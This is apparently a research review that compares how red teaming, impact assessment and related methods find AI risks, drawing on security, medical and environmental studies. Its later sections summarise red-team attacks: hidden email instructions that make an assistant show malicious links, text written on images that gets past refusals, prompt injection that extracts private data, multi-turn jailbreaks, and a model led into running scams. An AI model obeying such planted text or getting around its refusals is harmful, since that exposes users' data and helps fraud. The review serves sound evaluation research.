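Some researchers have tried to help people who struggle to think of risks on their own. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) began with model cards, the short documents in which developers describe their models. Of 450,000 cards on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, only 14 per cent mentioned risks, and 96 per cent of those had copied the text from a set of 2,672 originals.

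Their tool, RiskRAG, searches the original cards and 649 reports of real incidents for passages relevant to a given model. A language model then uses these passages to write a report that lists risks and mitigations for each of several likely uses. This is close to an automated environmental scan and probably shares the scan's bias towards known risks.

Rao and colleagues asked 50 developers to make the case for using an AI model in hiring, and 74 per cent preferred the RiskRAG report to an ordinary model card for the task. They then asked a second group of 115 developers, designers and media professionals to choose between two models for work in the media industry. With RiskRAG, participants gave better arguments for their choices and decided more cautiously.

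The participants were reading about risks that RiskRAG had already collected. The studies measured their satisfaction and the quality of a decision, so they can't show whether the tool helps people find more risks. Rao and colleagues came closer to measuring whether the risks themselves were better when they compared the quality and relevance of the tool's text with that of good model cards, but this still judged the tool against what other developers had thought to write.

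Other tools identify risks from a system's proposed use. As Rao and colleagues describe them, AHA! combines language models with crowdsourcing to anticipate harms before anyone builds a system, and Farsight helps people who write prompts for language models. Rao and colleagues object that neither tool accounts for the particular model. An image generator trained on pornography would get the same warnings as one trained on safe images, although the first is more likely to produce explicit pictures. Rao and colleagues made a rival tool, but their criticism identifies a real gap for anyone who wants to know the risks of a specific system.

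Researchers could test such a tool directly by giving it to half of a group of developers, asking the whole group to list the risks of the same product, and having independent judges count the distinct, realistic ones. They should also look for risks that only the developers without the tool found. If students' worries followed the questions on a form, developers' worries could also follow a tool's suggestions, and they might miss risks that the tool left out.

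### Who attacks and who judges

The best-known summary of what affects a red team's findings is in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI risks written with guidance from more than 100 experts. Bengio, Clare and colleagues warn that red teams may miss important classes of risk, and that a red team's failure to find a risk doesn't mean the risk is low. They say that a team's composition, its instructions, the number of rounds of attack and access to tools can significantly influence the results, including how much of the range of possible risks the team covers. The studies behind these four claims vary a good deal in how well they support them.

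The review cites *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) on the composition of red teams and the instructions they receive. The paper describes an exercise at Google in January 2024, in which 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a company's language model and tried to make it break its safety rules. When the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, each attacker was also given a group to target, defined by gender, race or both. Members of the targeted group made half of these attacks, and outsiders made the rest.

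Weidinger and colleagues expected people to know more of the slurs and stereotypes aimed at their own group, but they found no significant difference in how often attackers from the targeted group and attackers from outside it succeeded. This result is weak support for the claim that a team's composition changes what its attacks reveal. It doesn't show that the attackers' identity is irrelevant, since two teams could succeed equally often and expose different failures.

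Who judged the conversations made more difference. In the hate-speech conversations, raters from the targeted group said the model had broken the rule 50 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for other raters. For stereotypes the figures were 44 and 41 per cent, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The combined result is less clear. Raters from the targeted group found a violation in 45 per cent of cases, but the paper gives two figures for the other raters, 30 per cent in its text and 39 per cent in its table of results. Both are below the 41 per cent that the table gives for those raters on each rule separately, so the hate-speech result is safer to rely on.

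The two sets of raters often disagreed when the model referred to a group indirectly or offered a flattering stereotype. Raters who belonged to that group were more likely to call such replies violations. Other raters seemed more likely to excuse a conversation because the model had added a disclaimer or refused part of the request. A reply that every judge considers harmless is left out of the risk inventory, so the council might gain as much from asking a tenants' group to read the red team's transcripts as from asking it to attack the chatbot.

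### What the instructions ask for

Before each conversation in STAR, a program filled in a template that specified which rule the attacker should break, how hard to push, what kind of use to imitate and, for some rules, which group to target. The attacker chose the topic. Weidinger and colleagues hoped this would spread the attacks more evenly than open-ended instructions, which can lead everyone to try the same easy tricks.

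To check, they took samples from STAR, from an earlier exercise by Anthropic and from the public exercise at DEF CON. They added a sample of conversations that ordinary users of a company's chatbot had flagged because the model had behaved badly. Software grouped the nearly 15,000 conversations into 20 clusters by similarity, and reviewers labeled each cluster. The table shows five of the clusters.

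| Subject of the conversations | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race bias, women | 140 | 45 | 1,013 | 65 |
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 797 | 35 | 39 | 13 |
| Personal and financial data, celebrities | 122 | 494 | 7 | 24 |
| Advice and recommendations | 20 | 16 | 52 | 954 |
| Image analysis, software | 1 | 11 | 0 | 426 |
| All 20 clusters | 3,767 | 3,883 | 3,976 | 3,165 |

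The three exercises covered different topics. About a quarter of STAR's conversations fell into the cluster on gender and race bias, which its instructions targeted. Weidinger and colleagues infer that open-ended instructions give no broader coverage than structured ones, and that structured instructions let the organisers choose which topics to test.

However, Weidinger and colleagues' comparison can't establish much about open-ended instructions. They count DEF CON as a more open-ended exercise and note that its conversations clustered around subjects such as personal data, which they didn't regard as a main target. But DEF CON's fixed challenges included extracting a hidden credit card number, so the attackers may have talked about financial data because the organisers asked them to. The exercises also used different people and models, and the researchers acknowledge that they compared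 existing datasets rather than running a controlled experiment.

The last column of the table is more troubling for red teaming in general. Conversations about advice and recommendations made up 30 per cent of the conversations that users flagged, but less than 1 per cent of those in the three red-team exercises combined. Some of this gap has innocent explanations. Users may flag a reply for being useless, whereas red teams look for harm, and STAR's attackers couldn't upload files, which probably kept them away from image analysis. Still, a tenant who asks whether to claim housing benefit is asking for advice, and these red teams had very few conversations of that kind.

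Structured instructions can also reveal patterns that a looser search would probably miss. STAR combined race and gender systematically, so its organisers could test the combinations. They found that the model was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men, although neither race nor gender made a significant difference alone. A team that tested race and gender separately might therefore have reported no problem. The finding came from exploratory analysis and needs confirming.

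*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a more tightly controlled experiment, which kept the attacker the same and changed only its instructions. Before the experiment, the researchers reviewed 228 exercises and methods, of which 38 used human attackers. The instructions they found ranged from one line to several hundred words, and from a request to make the AI behave badly to a detailed list of harms. Two exercises that nominally tested the same system for the same harm could therefore have almost nothing in common.

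They then took five real sets of instructions, written for people by organisations such as Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set to ask for physical harm, psychological harm or harm to people's autonomy, each at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets in all. For physical harm, the vaguest version named only that category, the middle one specified loss of life, and the most detailed one asked about making a particular poison. An AI attacker wrote 100 prompts from each set, refined them and tried them on five models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Another AI model judged which attacks had worked.

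The vaguest and the most detailed instructions both led to more successful attacks than those in between. Short and long instructions also did better than medium-length ones. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm and less often when they defined the harm. Feffer and colleagues found the same patterns when they repeated the experiment with a more advanced model as both attacker and target.

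The result for level of detail is more convincing because the researchers varied the level of detail deliberately, whereas the examples, definitions and most differences in length came with the original five texts. A text that contains examples also differs from the others in tone and structure, and five texts are too few to separate these influences reliably. Another limitation is that the attackers were AI models following instructions meant for people. A bored human tester may depart from the instructions and find something new, which this experiment couldn't capture.

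Its measure of success also doesn't show how many kinds of risk were found, because an attacker who makes a model explain the same poison in 100 ways scores 100 per cent but identifies only one class of risk. Feffer and colleagues conclude that risk coverage is "a design decision rather than a discovery", but their attack results alone don't establish this. The clusters in STAR are better evidence, despite the looser comparison, because they show what the conversations were about.

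### Rounds of attack and access to tools

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that people holding conversations of several turns broke through models' defences far more often than automated attacks limited to one turn. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* relies on this paper for its discussion of the number of turns. The comparison changed both the attacker and the number of turns, so it can't show how much each contributed. It still gives a developer good reason to distrust a clean result from automated single-turn tests, since the council's tenants will usually ask more than one question.

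Bengio and colleagues cite two benchmarks, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, to support their claim about access to tools. The claim is plausible, since a chatbot could expose the council's case records only if it were connected to them. But HarmBench is a set of harmful requests chosen in advance. It can be used to measure how often attacks produce the listed behaviours, but not whether tools would lead a red team to a class of risk that nobody had listed.

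The review also cites doubts about whether red teaming gives reliable and reproducible results. These doubts come from *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), an earlier survey by some of the researchers who later tested instructions. The survey proposes questions for organisers to answer, including what they are testing, which threat they have in mind and what they will compare the results with. Publishing the answers with the instructions would make it easier to understand why two teams disagree, though it wouldn't make them agree.

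### Why sensitivity does not settle the ranking

The results of both methods therefore depend on choices made before anyone starts looking for risks. The evidence for this is stronger for forms and instructions than for the identity of the attackers. A method that is more sensitive to these choices can still find more risks on average, so it is not necessarily worse. Sensitivity can even be useful, as when a form prompts people to think about children, provided nobody mistakes its questions for a complete set.

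The existing numbers also can't be used to compare how sensitive the two methods are. Johnson and Heidari counted changes in students' top concerns, while Feffer and colleagues counted successful attacks, and there is no sensible way to convert one count into the other.

A fair trial is harder to design when results are sensitive to the form or instructions used. Suppose the council's chatbot had 20 classes of risk, and assessors found 8, 11 and 14 of them with three different forms, while red teams found 6, 10 and 15 with three different sets of instructions. Researchers who happened to pick the best form and the worst instructions would report that impact assessment won by 14 to 6, while others who picked the worst form and the best instructions would report that red teaming won by 15 to 8. Both reports would be honest, but neither result would be strong evidence about the methods in general.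 A trial that could rank them would need several forms, several sets of instructions and more than one team for each.

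## Comparisons of methods in security, medicine and environmental planning

Researchers in computer security and patient safety have run several search methods on the same system and compared the problems each one found. Environmental planners have checked, after a project was built, whether its predicted effects occurred. Nobody in these fields compared red teaming with an AI impact assessment, so the results are indirect evidence at best, but they give some idea of how much the findings of two methods overlap and how many risks both might miss.

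### Four searches of one medical records system

Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022), in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, used four techniques to look for security flaws in OpenMRS, an open-source medical records system with almost four million lines of code. In systematic penetration testing, testers carried out 131 planned tests based on a published security checklist. In exploratory penetration testing, 62 students attacked the system, guided by their own knowledge and instincts. Automated scanners attacked the running system without access to its code. Static analysis tools searched the code, without running it, for patterns that usually indicate a flaw.

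Systematic testing resembles targeted red teaming, and exploratory testing resembles open-ended red teaming. Static analysis has no exact counterpart among the methods for AI, but like impact assessment, it does not require the analyst to use the system.

The last column of the table uses the Top Ten, a standard list of categories of risk to web applications. One category was outside the scope of the study, so each technique could cover at most nine.

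| Technique | Flaws found | Found by no other technique | More severe flaws | Top Ten categories covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic testing | 37 | 11 | 32 | 9 |
| Exploratory testing | 185 | 157 | 165 | 7 |
| Automated scanners | 23 | 13 | 17 | 7 |
| Static analysis | 823 | 822 | 142 | 7 |

Which technique did best depends on the measure. Static analysis found the most flaws, exploratory testing found the most severe ones, and systematic testing covered the most categories. Of the students' 185 flaws, 119 were injection flaws, in which a system treats typed text as a command. The systematic testers found a fifth as many flaws but at least one in every category they could have covered, so finding more failure instances did not mean covering more risk classes.

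Static analysis shared only one flaw with the other techniques, an error page that revealed information about the system, which all four techniques found. Systematic and exploratory manual testing overlapped much more. Other techniques also found 26 of the 37 flaws from systematic testing. Exploratory testing must have found at least 17 of these, because the scanners shared only ten findings with any other technique, including the error page.

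The totals depend partly on how flaws were counted. Static analysis reported 233 functions that accepted requests too freely, which could let a malicious website act through the browser of someone who was logged in. The scanners reported a similar weakness once, for the whole application. Counting the 233 as one flaw would reduce the static analysis total from 823 to 591. The amount of effort also differed, and six students would probably have found fewer flaws than the 62 who took part.

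Austin's earlier study, *Improving the Security of Electronic Health Record Systems* (2011), applied the same four techniques to two smaller medical records systems, OpenEMR and Tolven eCHR. Of the 1,371 flaws that static analysis found, exploratory testing also found 5, automated scanning 5 and systematic testing 6. *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques* (Austin, Holmgreen and Williams, 2013) added a third system and again found that the techniques mostly turned up different flaws.

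The techniques therefore found largely different flaws in all four systems, but their ranking was not consistent. In Austin's study, systematic testing found every flaw in OpenEMR that exploratory testing found, and many more. Six people had spent a combined 30 hours exploring OpenEMR and found 12 flaws, while one person explored Tolven eCHR for 15 hours and found none. Two students later examined Tolven eCHR with tools and manual testing, and found flaws that all four techniques had missed, including an attack that worked in five input fields.

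The two studies also differ on which method finds flaws faster. Austin reported 71 flaws an hour from automated scanning of OpenEMR and 0.4 from exploring it. In the later study, teams of students averaged 0.55 flaws an hour with scanners and 2.22 by exploring. Elder and colleagues suspect that different ways of counting explain part of the difference. Their scanners produced 787 correct alerts, which they traced to 23 separate flaws, while Austin seems to have counted every alert as a flaw.

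The planned tests also influenced what systematic testing found. In the earlier experiments, 58 of the 137 tests and 99 of the 136 flaws concerned logging, which is how a system records who did what. In Elder and colleagues' study, 5 of the 131 tests and 3 of the 37 flaws did. The systems were different, so the tests may not explain the whole gap. But the pattern looks very much like that of the students whose worries about an AI product followed the questions on their assessment form.

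### Two workshops at an anticoagulation clinic

Hospitals have compared methods closer to impact assessment, because the participants sit in a room and think about what could go wrong. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) studied a London service in which pharmacists monitor patients who take warfarin, a drug that reduces blood clotting. Too much warfarin can cause bleeding and too little can allow a clot, so patients need regular blood tests and dose adjustments.

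One group used the Structured What If Technique (SWIFT), a form of guided brainstorming. The facilitators went through a diagram of the clinic's work and asked what would happen if each step went wrong. For the first step, they asked, "What if the patient list was not obtained?" and then asked about the likely effects. The group then chose the three risks it considered most important.

The other group used Healthcare Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (HFMEA), which is slower and more formal. For each step in the same diagram, participants listed the ways it could fail (failure modes) and the possible causes. They rated each failure mode from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and severity, then used a grid to convert the two ratings into a colour, from green to red. For amber and red failures, they used a decision tree, a fixed series of questions, to decide whether further analysis was needed.

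The city council could use either technique on its benefits chatbot. For the step where a tenant uploads a payslip, a SWIFT facilitator might ask what happens if the payslip belongs to somebody else. An HFMEA group might list "the chatbot misreads the income", give a blurred photograph as a cause, and rate the failure 4 for likelihood and 3 for severity.

The two workshops at the clinic had different participants, but each had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. The SWIFT group identified 61 risks in two hours, and the HFMEA group identified 72 in six. Potts and colleagues found that 17 of the SWIFT risks fully matched a risk on the HFMEA list, 11 partially matched one and 33 had no match. The HFMEA group gave 12 of its risks the highest rating and marked them for further analysis. None of these 12 fully matched a SWIFT risk, five partially matched one, and seven,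 including recording the wrong dose, had no match.

The two groups at the clinic had different members and very different amounts of time, so the differences in the risks they found may not be due to technique alone. Potts and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which Shebl and colleagues had two groups apply the same failure analysis to the same process, and only a small number of risks appeared on both lists. Some of the disagreement at the clinic might therefore have occurred even if both groups had used SWIFT.

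Both groups missed some risks. The clinic's investigations of past incidents had identified communication with other services, particularly family doctors, as a major problem, but it was largely absent from both lists. Nobody in either workshop mentioned hygiene or needle safety, although the patients were having blood tests. Participants in the HFMEA workshop asked how well patients understood their treatment, then set the question aside because it didn't fit the procedure.

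Potts and colleagues mostly blame the diagram, which covered only the tasks under the clinic's own control. Both groups started from it, so their analyses had the same gaps. The same could happen to the council if its red team and its assessors both worked from a supplier's description that omitted the telephone desk.

Potts and colleagues recommend combining several methods, including some based on past incidents. Many hospitals seem to use only one method of hazard analysis, at least in their published studies. Researchers used a single method in 49 of the 62 studies covered by *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (2025).

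### Estimating what both lists miss

The overlap between two searches for risks can be used to estimate how many risks both missed. Statisticians call this method "capture-recapture" because zoologists use it to count animals. For example, they catch some fish, mark and release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one method finds 40 risks, another finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second method has found 12 of the first method's 40, or 30 per cent. If it finds 30 per cent of all risks, then its own list of 30 must be 30 per cent of the total, and the total is 100. In general,

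estimated total = (risks on list 1 × risks on list 2) / risks on both lists.

If one list contains 40 risks, the other contains 30, and 12 appear on both, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different risks, so an estimated 42 have not been found.

If the lists share only 3 risks, the estimate rises to 40 × 30 / 3 = 400. The two methods have then found 67 different risks, leaving an estimated 333 unidentified. The 27 new risks added by the second method are therefore apparently a reason for the developer to be alarmed rather than pleased.

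For the clinic, Potts and colleagues used a version of this formula adjusted for small numbers and counted each partial match as half a match. They estimated a total of 190 risks. The two workshops had found about 110 different risks between them, which would leave about 80 unfound. The estimate depends heavily on how partial matches are counted. The same formula gives about 150 if they count as full matches and about 260 if they don't count at all. Matches were also hard to judge, and two of the researchers agreed only moderately well when they first sorted the risks independently.

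The formula also assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning that a risk on the first list is as likely as any other to be on the second. This assumption can fail in either direction. If both methods tend to find the same obvious risks and miss the same obscure ones, the overlap will be large and the estimate too low. There is good reason to suspect this at the clinic, because the two groups shared a diagram and neither was likely to find a risk outside it. The figure of 190 may therefore be closer to an estimate of the risks within the diagram than of all the risks.

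The formula overestimates the total when two methods look for different kinds of risk. Suppose a chatbot has 85 risks. Red teamers could find 50 of them by talking to it, and assessors could find 40 by thinking about the service around it, but only 5 are visible to both. The red team finds 80 per cent of its 50, which is 40 risks, and the assessors find 75 per cent of their 40, which is 30. On average, they will share 5 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 3. The formula then gives a total of 40 × 30 / 3 = 400, although there are only 85 risks and the two teams have found 67 of them.

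The formula gives an even more extreme estimate for OpenMRS. Exploratory testing found 185 flaws and static analysis found 823, with only one in common, which implies a total of 152,255, or roughly one flaw for every 26 lines of code. It is much more likely that the two techniques detect different kinds of flaws.

Red teaming and impact assessment probably differ at least as much as those two techniques do, so a small overlap between their lists would be weak evidence that hundreds of risks remain unfound. The calculation makes more sense for two red teams with similar instructions, or for two groups of assessors, provided the teams don't talk to each other. Even then, it would cover only the risks that their shared method can reveal. With three or more lists, statisticians can allow for some of the dependence between them, but their models still can't account for risks that none of the methods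 could have found.

The estimate also counts a trivial risk the same as a deadly one, although most of the danger may come from a few risks. *Prospective methods for identifying perioperative risk‐assessment methods for patient safety*, a review of surgical research, describes a SWIFT study that listed 102 risks. The study's top 20 recommendations were thought to cover about three-quarters of the total estimated risk.

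### What a clean test can rule out

Two other calculations use only test results. The first puts an upper limit on the rate of a failure that testers have looked for but never seen. If the failure occurs with probability *p* each time someone uses a system, the chance of not seeing it in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit, at 95 per cent confidence, is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent. For large *n* it is very close to 3/*n*, so statisticians call the result the rule of three.

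After 3,000 trials with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent. The true rate could be zero, but the test can't rule out one failure in every thousand uses. If tenants ask the council's chatbot 100,000 questions a year, that could mean 100 failures, which would be serious if each one disclosed somebody's bank details. Reducing the limit to one failure a year would take about 300,000 trials with no failures.

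The second calculation estimates how likely further testing is to find new types of failure. Suppose a red team has recorded 500 findings and sorted them into types, and 45 of the findings are the only examples of their type. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next finding will be of a new type is 45/500, or 9 per cent.

If a randomly chosen one of the 500 findings had come last, it would have been a new type only if no other finding was of the same type, which is true of 45 of the 500. When many types have turned up only once, there are probably more to come, but when nearly every type has turned up many times, the next finding will probably be of a familiar type.

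The 9 per cent is the chance that the next finding will be of a new type, not the share of types still missing. It could come from nine unseen types that each make up 1 per cent of findings, or from 900 that each make up 0.01 per cent. The estimate also depends on how finely the team divides its findings. If the team counts every differently worded prompt as a separate type, almost every finding will be the only one of its kind, and the estimate will approach 100 per cent.

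Both calculations assume that the trials are random samples from some larger set, such as all the questions that tenants will ask. Adversarial prompts are not random samples, because a tester chooses a prompt she thinks might work and tries something similar if the reply looks promising. Her colleagues copy the trick, and a script may then send a thousand variations of it. Three thousand prompts produced this way might contain only a few dozen independent ideas, so applying the rule of three to them would make the chatbot look much safer than the test had shown.

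Adversarial testing can also make a system look worse than it is in normal use. If a red team succeeds with 20 per cent of its attacks, it doesn't follow that a fifth of tenants will have a problem, because few tenants will attack the chatbot. A low failure rate is also weak evidence that the system is safe from a real attacker, because a swindler who knows a prompt that exposes a stranger's claim can use it repeatedly, even if tenants would rarely type it by accident.

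The Good-Turing estimate has a similar problem. Many types will appear only once if the organisers reward testers for original findings, but few will if everyone uses the same easy trick. The estimate therefore partly reflects the organisers' instructions, and it could change sharply when a tester with a different background joins.

A developer can avoid some of these problems by drawing test questions at random from a realistic collection, such as the questions tenants already ask by telephone. The rule of three would then be reasonable for ordinary use, if callers and chatbot users ask similar things and the testers can recognise a wrong answer. It would still be useless for harms that can't be seen in any single reply, such as eligible tenants giving up on their claims.

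### Checking predictions years later

Environmental planners have used impact assessment for much longer than AI developers have, but they know less than one might expect about how reliable it is. *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, from EIANZ, a professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, refers to only a handful of studies that have tried to verify the accuracy of predictions.

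*Auditing the precision and accuracy of environmental impact predictions in Australia* (Buckley, 1991) reports what its author describes as the first national audit of such predictions. He selected the predictions that were specific enough to test from among many vague statements, and compared them with later monitoring results. Their average accuracy was 44 per cent. Predictions were less accurate where the actual impact was worse than predicted (33 per cent) than where it was as predicted or milder (53 per cent).

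*Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (2000) reports a more favourable result from Britain. The researchers examined 865 predictions about 28 projects, were able to check 488, and judged 79 per cent of those accurate or nearly accurate. The two figures aren't really comparable, because Buckley measured how close numerical predictions came to the result, while the British researchers sorted theirs into accurate and inaccurate, so a prediction could be some way out and still count as nearly accurate.

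The finding that nobody could check 377 of the British predictions may be the more useful one for AI developers. Almost no evidence could contradict an assessor who writes that the council's chatbot "may affect tenants' trust". If she writes instead that fewer tenants over 70 will apply in the first year, the council can check her prediction.

Auditors also have to allow for harms that were prevented. *Environmental auditing*, a study of artificial waterways in Western Australia, sensibly checks whether the predictions were accurate separately from whether the required measures to limit the damage were put in place and enforced.

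All these audits measure accuracy but not completeness, because they start with a list of predictions and check what happened. An assessment with three accurate predictions would get full marks even if it had missed the project's worst effect. To measure completeness, an audit would have to start with the effects that occurred and check how many the assessment had included.

*A retrospective view of the quality of the fauna component* reviews the wildlife section of the environmental impact statement for Olympic Dam, an Australian mine, after ten years of monitoring. The statement had confirmed or predicted more than 95 per cent of the amphibian, reptile and bird species recorded at the site. Its predictions for mammals were less accurate. The assessors' pilot survey of the site had been of little value, but their review of existing literature had been essential.

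This is a proper estimate of completeness, since its denominator came from later observation. But it covers only a list of animals, and finding out which birds live near a mine is much easier than predicting what the mine will do to them. The study also came from the mine's operator, which had an interest in the result. Still, outside information turned up more than a brief look at the site did, which is modest evidence in favour of environmental scans.

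Conservation researchers have checked a horizon scan more directly. In 2009 a group of them chose 15 little-known issues that could become important for biodiversity. *Ten years on* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the issues and reported that five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had had widespread effects. Six had had moderate effects, one had had little effect, and three had not emerged.

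Eleven out of 15 is a good result for issues that few people had heard of. The scan is also cheap. *Conservation issues on the horizon* (2019), written by its organisers, puts the total annual budget at £9,000. The paper also says that the most successful issues tend to be specific, such as invasive lionfish colonising the Atlantic, and that vague ones are difficult to respond to.

There are two reasons to be careful with the result. The organisers were reviewing their own scan, and they judged the issues partly by coverage in scientific journals and the news, which the scan itself may have encouraged. More importantly for completeness, the scan's list was limited to 15 issues and the review followed only those, so the result can't show how many other important issues emerged over the same ten years.

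### How much of this applies to AI

The result most likely to carry over to AI is the low overlap between searches that examine different things. Static analysis shared only one finding with the other techniques in the OpenMRS study, even though the researchers all used the same definition of a flaw and the same list of categories. Red teams look for failures of the system and AI assessors look for effects on people, so their lists would probably overlap very little too. That is a good reason to expect a second method to find new risks, but it doesn't indicate which method would find more.

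None of the comparisons in these studies is close enough to settle that question. Static analysis can find a flaw in the code, but it can't show that people without internet access will wait longer for help. The two workshops at the clinic compared one structured discussion with another, and nobody tried attacking the clinic to find weaknesses. These gaps matter more than the studies' age or small size.

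Counting flaws is hard in security and probably harder in AI. Security researchers can usually trace several alerts to one faulty piece of code and count them as one flaw. When a thousand prompts make a language model give dangerous advice, there may be no single piece of code behind them, so one reasonable person could count one failure and another could count fifty.

The risks that impact assessors list are also much harder to verify than a red team's findings. Austin examined 7,351 security warnings from static analysis and rejected 5,980 as false alarms. He could sometimes judge a warning in five to ten seconds by looking at the code. A prediction that tenants will hide an illness from a chatbot cannot be checked that quickly. A comparison of the two methods before release would therefore tend to favour impact assessment, because researchers could reject a red team's false findings but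 would have to accept most of the assessors' plausible ones.

Of the findings from these fields, success rates transfer least well to AI systems. A static analysis tool produces the same warnings every time it is run on the same code, but a language model can answer the same question correctly one day and wrongly the next. A supplier may also replace the model before anyone has finished checking the predictions about it, whereas an Australian assessor could return to the same mine ten years later to check a prediction.

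## What red teams and field tests found on real systems

Tests of real AI products give more direct evidence than searches of medical records software. Microsoft's red team has published an account of its work on more than 100 products. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested the same applications with both red teaming and field testing, in which ordinary people use a system for realistic tasks. The Microsoft and NIST accounts describe particular failures in useful detail but give much less information about how many kinds of risk the testers found.

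### Microsoft's hundred products

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes each attack in five parts: the system, the actor the testers imitate, the actor's steps, the weakness that lets them succeed, and the impact. In the paper's example, the system is an assistant that summarises emails and the actor is a scammer. The scammer sends an email with a hidden instruction, and the assistant follows it and shows the user a malicious link. The weakness is that language models have difficulty distinguishing their instructions from the text they are processing, and the impact could be stolen data.

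Users can trigger failures without meaning to. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) criticises safety tests involving people for often assuming that users are malicious. Microsoft's team imitates both attackers and ordinary users who run into a failure by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when a user gets it by accident than when an attacker has worked to produce it. The council's housing-benefit chatbot would need both kinds of test, but far more of its users would be confused tenants than fraudsters.

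Before attacking, the team considers which impacts a product could have, given what it can do and where people will use it, and then works backwards to the ways someone might cause them. This first step is very similar to an impact assessment, so the team's findings don't come from attacking alone.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that red teaming can discover new categories of harm, whereas benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) measure known harms. For example, the team thought that the newest models might be more persuasive than earlier chatbots and wondered how criminals could use them. It then got a model to accept the aim of scamming people and connected it to speech software so that the model could speak with a victim. The attack showed that an automated scam was feasible. The idea came from thinking about what the model could do, so an assessor could have had it too, but she couldn't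 have shown that it worked.

The account includes no count of the problems the team found, so readers can't tell whether the team found many kinds of risk across its 80 operations or the same few repeatedly. In 2021 the team worked mainly on application security, and since then it has increasingly tested for harmful content as well. Bullwinkel and colleagues call such harms pervasive.

### A security flaw and a social harm

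In one operation, testers examined a service that used generative AI to process videos and found that it relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used video program. That version could let an attacker reach the company's internal systems by making the server send requests on the attacker's behalf. The testers scanned the services behind the application, wrote a malicious playlist file, uploaded it, and watched the replies for details of those systems. Engineers then updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network. The flaw was a well-known type in ordinary software, and a red team that only typed prompts into the model would probably have missed it.

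Another operation looked for gender bias in an image generator. The testers wrote prompts about people such as a secretary and a boss without giving their genders, ran each prompt 50 times, and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. The published account shows four of the pictures but doesn't give the counts. Repetition matters because one picture of a female secretary isn't a failure. If, for example, 45 of the 50 secretaries were women, the testers could be fairly confident that the generator would draw a woman between 79 and 96 per cent of the time. Red teaming can therefore reveal some harms that a single output wouldn't show, if the testers repeat the prompt and count the results.

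A questionnaire could plausibly have identified the general risk in most of the five cases that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe. Stereotyping is a familiar risk, and several students in Johnson and Heidari's classroom experiment listed it after using Microsoft's own assessment form. An assessor thinking about vulnerable users might well have thought of another of the five cases, a distressed person confiding in a chatbot. If asked about misuse, she would probably have thought of scams and illegal content. Someone who knew that the service used FFmpeg could even have named it when asked about outdated components.

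An assessor could have listed privacy as a risk, but the specific failures would have been much harder to predict. In one operation, a model that could read images usually refused typed requests for help with illegal acts, but often complied when the testers wrote the instructions on a picture. In another, the testers used prompts in a less common language to discover the names of a product's internal functions. They then hid instructions in material the product would read, had it write a program that ran those functions, and used the program to extract private data.

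Bullwinkel and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their advice, so the cases can't show what share of a red team's findings would have come up in a questionnaire. They also warn about counting findings, because when a prompt produces harmful content, the team may not know how often it would do so again, why it worked, or whether everyone would agree that the result is harmful. Traditional security flaws are usually easier to reproduce and explain.

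### NIST's three kinds of test

NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) pilot came closer to comparing methods. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications, which NIST tested in three scenarios. A television guide had to avoid spoilers, a meal planner had to respect users' diets, and a travel planner had to give accurate information.

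These scenarios were harmless substitutes for more serious risks. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024) explain in *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* that spoilers stood in for dangerous information, such as details of biological materials. Diets stood in for the risk that a system works less well for some groups, and travel advice for the risk that it states falsehoods confidently.

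NIST used model testing, red teaming and field testing. In model testing, it sent each application a short script, with three prompts about television, eight about meals and five about travel. One prompt requested hamburgers and hot dogs for someone with coeliac disease. The red teamers had to make the applications break their rules, for instance by getting the travel planner to give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. The field testers planned a meal or a trip, or looked up a series they hadn't finished. Seven annotators then judged the 508 dialogues, and the red teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires.

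Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, explain how NIST combined the results. It converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 10, with higher numbers meaning more risk. It then calculated a score for the annotators and, except in model testing, another for the testers, and averaged the two to get the score for that kind of test. For example, annotators gave the travel planner 3.52 for red teaming and the red teamers' own answers came to 2.24, so its red-teaming score was 2.88.

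The overall score was the highest of the three. The table shows the scores for three published examples, with the overall score in bold. The last three rows give annotators' scores on one question, whether the application broke its rules by revealing something forbidden or withholding something allowed.

| Test | Travel planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | **6.30** |
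| Red teaming | **2.88** | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | **4.29** | 2.80 |
| Broken rules in model testing | 3.00 | 5.00 | 5.33 |
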